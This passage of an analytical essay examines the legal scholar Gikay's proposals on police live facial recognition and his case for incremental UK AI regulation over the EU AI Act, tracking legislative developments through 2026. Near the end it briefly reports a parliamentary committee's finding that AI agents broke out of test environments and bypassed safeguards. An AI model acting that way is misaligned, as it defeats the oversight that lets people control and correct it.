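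Gikay addresses Fussey, Murray and Carlo by name. Ryder and Radiya-Dixit published their reports before his first article on police use, so neither was replying to him.

### The proposals in practice

In the Cambridge Law Journal article, Gikay makes four main proposals:

- National rules should reserve LFR for serious crimes and for finding vulnerable people, with some room for exceptions.
- The police should have reason to expect people on the watch list at the chosen place, limit the time, and take special care near sites such as schools and places of worship.
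- Signs on the spot should tell people who is watching and how to complain. The police need not announce deployments in advance, which helps suspects stay away.
- Alternatively, the police should use LFR openly only to find vulnerable people and prevent crime or violence, for instance at public events. They should search for suspects covertly, with a judge's approval except in urgent cases.

Suppose the police are looking for a man wanted for robbery who usually visits a certain shopping street on Saturdays. Robbery would probably count as serious, and the police have a reason to choose that street and that day. They could set up a camera for a few hours and put out signs. But the man might see a sign and turn back, so Gikay would prefer a hidden camera. The software would then scan every other shopper without their knowledge. Gikay's reason for having signs is accountability, but these shoppers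 could hardly hold the police to account for an operation they never heard of.

Judicial approval is therefore essential to this proposal, but the article seems to misstate the current law. Gikay writes that a judge must already approve covert surveillance of this kind, citing section 32A of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, but that section applies to local authorities. A senior police officer can authorise such surveillance without a judge, so requiring judicial approval would add a new safeguard.

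Suppose the police want to use live facial recognition (LFR) at an anti-government protest. If they are looking for someone who once held up an insulting placard, the offence is too minor and the setting too political to justify it. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case. If they expect a man wanted for a stabbing, it is less clear whether they could use LFR, because the article rejects a blanket ban and calls for weighing the threat against the effect on the protest. He was stricter in Policing Insight, where, according to Kania in *Do not ban but regulate police use of live facial recognition*, he suggested guidance barring LFR from political events. The stricter rule seems better, since people deciding whether to attend a protest cannot predict how an officer will weigh the risks.

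Brunel's press release on the article is headlined *Existing laws are enough for live facial recognition in public places* (Brunel University London). This is stronger than the article, which finds gaps in the rules on watch lists, places and authorisation. But Gikay's quotes in the release are nearly as strong. He says he found no evidence to justify "enacting statutory law", and then asks for a national policy against using live facial recognition for minor crimes. He also opposed that use in the Guardian.

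### The move towards a statute

In December 2025 the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* calls current oversight a "patchwork" of bodies that is hard to understand. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, dated 12 January, supports legislation. His position has changed twice:

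| | November 2022 | November 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute? | Yes | No, policies or secondary legislation | Yes, with details in secondary rules |
| Which crimes? | Maximum sentence of about three years or more | Serious and high-priority crimes | Serious harm, with exceptions |
| Who approves? | A court or similar body, every time | The police for open use, a judge as well for covert use | The police for most uses, an independent body for normally excluded offences |

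In the 2026 response, Gikay still emphasizes evidence and flexibility and opposes bans and moratoria, which he says would prevent the police from gathering the evidence that good rules require. But he now proposes that Parliament set the general principles and main safeguards. In substance, he has accepted Ryder's demand for a statute but rejected the pause.

The response is also more specific than the article. Gikay would exempt searches for vulnerable people from any seriousness test. Other uses would have to address serious harm, and offences punishable by a fine or a short prison term could not justify an LFR deployment on their own. Police could still add people wanted for such offences to a watch list drawn up mainly for serious offences. He cites a government survey in which 56% of respondents found LFR acceptable for antisocial behaviour, compared with 88–89% for terrorism and murder.

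He also proposes a single regulator that would set technical standards and handle every complaint about police biometrics, including those that now go to the ICO. This improves considerably on his earlier treatment of redress, because someone in Thompson's position could complain without working out which law the police had broken.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The planned Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Businesses would get a separate code. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supported the plan but wanted more detail on oversight.

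Police use of LFR has gone beyond what Gikay described in his 2023 article. He wrote of cameras that officers took away after use, and argued that human rights law would stop the police from building permanent LFR infrastructure that they could switch on at will. The civil liberties group Liberty reports fixed cameras in Croydon, a doubling of Met deployments and children on watch lists in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, its response to the same consultation. It wants rules modelled on the EU AI Act.

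The Home Office is also considering LFR at transport hubs and public events to find people who have re-entered the country unlawfully, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Such uses will depend on how the law distinguishes serious from minor offences. In 2022, Gikay suggested a threshold of three years' imprisonment, but his 2026 response excludes only "short" terms of imprisonment, without defining "short".

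## The case against copying the EU AI Act

Gikay turned to AI regulation in general in June 2023, five months before his main article on police cameras. In a blog post, *The UK's pro-innovation AI regulatory framework is a step in the right direction*, he welcomed the AI white paper the UK government had published that March and its plan for existing regulators to apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency. He liked the plan because these regulators already knew their industries, could respond to evidence of harm as it appeared, and could change their guidance without waiting for Parliament. He distrusted the alternative, a single AI regulator for every sector, and cited the ICO as a warning. The ICO enforces data protection law across the whole economy and, in his view, had "failed miserably".

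Even then he wanted more law than the government offered. The white paper did not legally require regulators to apply the principles, and Gikay saw no reason why companies like Google would follow guidelines that nobody could enforce. For example, he noted that the Equality Act requires public authorities to consider how their software affects different groups, but private companies have no such duty and could ignore that part of the fairness principle. He therefore called for a statute that would require regulators to enforce the principles but let them decide how. This is a sensible compromise, although it is hard to reconcile with his praise in the same post for a framework without a statute.

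### The 2024 article

Gikay developed the argument a year later in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024), in the International Journal of Law and Information Technology. The EU had adopted the AI Act by then, and he devoted much of the article to its flaws. He also criticised Britain more bluntly than before, writing that its policy took flexibility "to the extreme". He repeated his call for a statutory duty and added that the central body should be able to demand detailed reports from regulators. In September 2024 he criticised the Act for a general audience in EUobserver.

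The article makes five arguments:

1. The Act's fixed risk categories regulate some AI too heavily and some too lightly.
2. The EU chose these categories largely to fit its product safety laws.
3. Incrementalism, his step-by-step approach, can include risk-based rules.
4. Incrementalism would not make British technology companies less competitive.
5. It is compatible with human rights.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

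The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of psychological manipulation. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, minimal transparency duties on low-risk systems, and no duties on all other systems. Some scholars count these other systems as a fourth category, but Gikay objects that the Act does not apply to them. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have extra rules, which he leaves for separate treatment.

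A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as medical software, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as part of a lift, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

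The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Gikay cites an industry estimate that compliance costs between €193,000 and €330,000, including a quality management system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The two estimates may not cover the same work, but they differ so much that the one Gikay cites is a poor guide to the typical cost.

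Gikay calls the Act's method of sorting AI uses into fixed risk categories compartmentalised risk classification. He objects that a dangerous use escapes the strict duties if it is missing from the lists, while a harmless one may have to meet them because it is listed.

### Examples of under- and over-regulation

His first example of under-regulation is migration. The Act covers software that assesses the risk posed by an individual migrant, but not software that forecasts how many people will arrive from a region. A government could use such a forecast to plan for new arrivals or to intercept them at sea. The European Parliament tried to add forecasting software to the Act in 2023, but the final text left it out. Data protection law may not help, because the software can use data about conflicts and natural disasters instead of personal data.

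Another example is the AI that banks use to spot possible money laundering, which could unfairly single out people of a particular race or religion. The Act's law enforcement category covers systems used by the police or on their behalf. A bank that reports a suspicious transaction is meeting its own legal obligation, so Gikay concludes that its software falls outside the category.

He makes the same point about software that audits company expenses, and compares it with the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty software led to the prosecution of more than 700 branch managers. The comparison doesn't fit well, because the Post Office's software was an ordinary accounting system and even a perfect list of high-risk AI would not have included it.

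Gikay uses delivery robots as an example of over-regulation. A robot with a seat and three wheels may fall under the EU's rules for light vehicles, and one without a seat under its rules for machinery. If the applicable law requires outside assessment, the Act classifies the robot's AI as high-risk, whether the robot works in a quiet warehouse or on a busy street. The example is weaker for vehicles than for machinery, because Article 2 of the Act exempts AI in vehicles from most of the high-risk duties and leaves the details to vehicle law.

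Gikay overstates both cases in the Brunel University London press release. He describes AI used in migration and border management as outside the high-risk category, although migration is one of the eight areas in Annex III. He also treats delivery robots as high-risk without mentioning the condition about outside assessment.

The article also cites a study in which the German initiative Applied AI examined 100 AI systems and could not tell whether 40% of them were high-risk. This is good evidence that the lists are hard to apply, but the general principle Gikay proposes would probably leave even more companies unsure.

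The Act provides two ways to adjust which systems count as high-risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Developers can also exempt a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Gikay finds both inadequate. He is right about the limit to eight areas, since a new kind of risk may fit none of them. The delay is less of a problem, because six months is quick compared with passing a statute in Britain.

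### The influence of product safety law

Gikay traces the Act's high-risk categories to laws that the EU already had for products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The Commission did not want to disrupt those laws, so it treated AI in the products as high-risk wherever the laws required outside assessment. It then added Annex III for AI that is not part of any such product. In his view, this modelled the Act on safety rules for traditional products, which deal with health and consumer protection and were never meant to prevent discrimination or protect privacy. He warns that Britain could make the same mistake, because it has kept EU-derived rules on toys, medical devices and lifts.

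This convincingly explains how the Act treats products. It explains less about Annex III, where the headings on policing, migration and employment are clearly about people's rights. Lawmakers often use lists simply because companies want to know in advance whether a law applies to them.

### A general principle and a central authority

Gikay would replace the fixed lists with a general principle that an AI use is high-risk if it is likely to harm the public interest. The law could give examples, but the list would stay open. His model is the GDPR, which requires an organisation to assess the impact of any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. It names three cases in which the assessment is compulsory, such as large-scale monitoring of public places, and leaves regulators to add more. Gikay would have regulators write guidance on the AI principle and courts settle disputes.

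He combines this with what he calls coordinate sectoralism, in which separate sector regulators make and enforce the rules while a central body coordinates their work. He contrasts it with American privacy law, which grew partly by accident as Congress added privacy rules to the laws of one sector after another. Every regulator would have a legal duty to apply the same principles. The central body, an AI Authority, would monitor the regulators, demand reports, comment on draft guidance and make non-binding recommendations. Ministers would put the details in secondary legislation, which Parliament can pass more quickly than a full statute.

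The theory behind this comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that policymakers facing a complex problem should take small steps because they cannot know enough to solve it all at once. This is a good reason to keep rules easy to change, but it does not show that thirteen regulators will learn faster than one. Gikay also concedes that sectoral regulators can overlap and enforce the law inconsistently.

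He is also careless about the legal basis. He refers to a "UK AI Act" that requires the government to create the AI Authority, but this was a private member's bill that never became law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced it in 2023. Gikay thought the bill too sparse and wanted major revisions.

### A mortgage and a small loan

To take an example that is not Gikay's, suppose a lender uses the same machine-learning software to score applicants for a £200,000 mortgage and a £300 loan. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. It makes an exception for detecting fraud but none for small sums, so both uses are high-risk. The exemption for narrow tasks does not apply, because scoring an applicant involves profiling. The developer must meet the full set of duties for the software, and the lender must assess how both uses affect applicants' fundamental rights.

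Under Gikay's principle, a regulator would look at the harm each use could do. Wrongly refusing a mortgage could leave a family without a home, so the mortgage would almost certainly be high-risk. The small loan might be low-risk if most customers use it to buy phones, but not if they borrow to avoid eviction. The regulator would have to study the lender's customers before deciding, and until then the lender would not know which duties applied.

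This lender would save little under the more flexible test, because its software would have to meet the stricter standard for mortgages anyway. The test would instead benefit companies that make only small, low-stakes loans. It still makes finer distinctions than the ban in Gikay's PhD thesis, which exempted small loans.

His discussion of credit scoring in the article concerns explanations. The GDPR already gives applicants some right to an explanation, but a developer may not keep the records needed to provide one. A British regulator could use the transparency principle to require those records without a new statute. This example shows his method at its best, because the right already exists and only the records needed to fulfil it are missing.

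### Competitiveness and human rights

The Act applies to foreign companies if they supply AI in the EU or if people there use its output. Gikay argues that British exporters will have to comply whatever Britain does, while companies that sell only at home could avoid the cost. He sees no reason for Britain, whose real strength is innovation, to compete with the EU in setting standards.

This works for a company with only British customers. An exporter may have to satisfy two sets of rules, and Gikay answers only that it can adjust its strategy. He gives no figures on how many companies are in each position, so his claim that incrementalism would help the whole sector is a guess.

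Gikay admits that his argument on human rights is brief. The Act requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess how that use affects fundamental rights. Gikay thinks this leaves out too many private companies and points out that Britain could require such assessments under any system. He is right about Britain, but this only shows that incrementalism permits good protection, and a country still has to legislate for it.

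### Scepticism about extinction risk

Gikay opens the article by warning about exaggerated claims on both sides. One of his examples is a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in which company executives and academics called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. He complains that they did not explain how AI could cause extinction. He also cites Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who suspected large companies of promoting the fear so that regulation would burden their open-source competitors.

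The statement explains nothing because its organisers kept it to one sentence, to open up discussion among people who disagreed about the details. Some signatories had made the argument elsewhere, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who described that month how an AI pursuing its own goals could become dangerous. Ng's theory does not fit Geoffrey Hinton either, because he had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Even where a company has a commercial motive, the danger may be real.

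Parliament has since taken up the question. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they are the kind of evidence Gikay asks for, and they concern the general-purpose models he left out of his analysis.

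### The case for a dedicated law

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, it concluded that existing law was "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

The committee's main reason challenges Gikay's assumption that suppliers will build unbiased software to win business from public authorities that have to avoid discrimination. The committee found that powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although these organisations are often less able to identify the risks. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it adds that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop developers from releasing dangerous ones. Adjusting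 the existing law will do little about these problems if that law hardly applies to developers.

The committee's bill would sort AI by risk, ban some uses and require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that the committee thinks the EU AI Act could be a useful starting point for developers' duties.

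The committee agrees with Gikay more than this suggests. It prefers broad principles in the statute and details in codes that are easier to update, and it wants lighter rules for low-risk systems. *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026), a submission to the committee, likewise recommends putting AI principles into law as part of an agile, risk-based system. The committee and Gikay disagree mainly about who should be in charge. The committee wants one regulator with the power to punish companies, while Gikay wants a coordinator that can only make recommendations to other regulators.

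Lord Holmes agrees with the committee. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, he argues that having many regulators without AI expertise amounts to having no competent regulator. He also rejects the government's "wait and see" approach in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Regulators told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation as well as legal powers. Gikay addresses cooperation in his proposals but says little about money, and a regulator that cannot afford specialists will do little to carry out a new duty.

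The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced an AI Bill. Its response to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, campaigners complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that it had still not appeared. The next day, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common international safeguards through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated law at home.

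Meanwhile, the government is adding powers to other legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes an October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is closer to Gikay's step-by-step method than to the committee's plan. But the regulators still have no general duty to apply the five principles, a duty he has been calling for since 2023.

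### The AI Act since 2024

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *Tech regulation quarterly newsletter autumn 2024* gives the original timetable, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Already in force |
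| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Already in force |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mills in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026.

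The delay somewhat supports Gikay's warning about the burden on business. As ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains, the amendments also simplify the duties of smaller organisations, the group he worried about most. They add restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, which supports his point that lawmakers cannot list every harmful use in advance.

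But he also predicted that the EU would find the Act hard to change, partly because changing it would send a political message. The European Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026, less than two years after the Act's publication and before most of the high-risk rules applied. The EU can evidently revise the law faster than he expected, at least when companies are pressing for relief.

The amendments kept the eight areas in Annex III and the main duties attached to them, so Gikay's central objection to fixed categories still applies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and still considers the rules for high-risk AI excessive.

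One of his lesser criticisms is out of date. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have tied help with proving claims to the high-risk category, and he feared that people harmed by other AI systems would miss out. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the proposal was officially withdrawn, so people harmed by high-risk systems will not get this help either.

Gikay has always overstated the contrast between one European enforcer and many British ones. He writes that the Act creates a single enforcement authority in each member state, but it allows a state to appoint several and puts financial supervisors in charge of high-risk AI at banks. The EU will therefore use some sector expertise when the duties on credit scoring begin in December 2027. Until then, neither Gikay nor his critics can cite a case in which the high-risk rules have overburdened a company or failed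 to protect someone.
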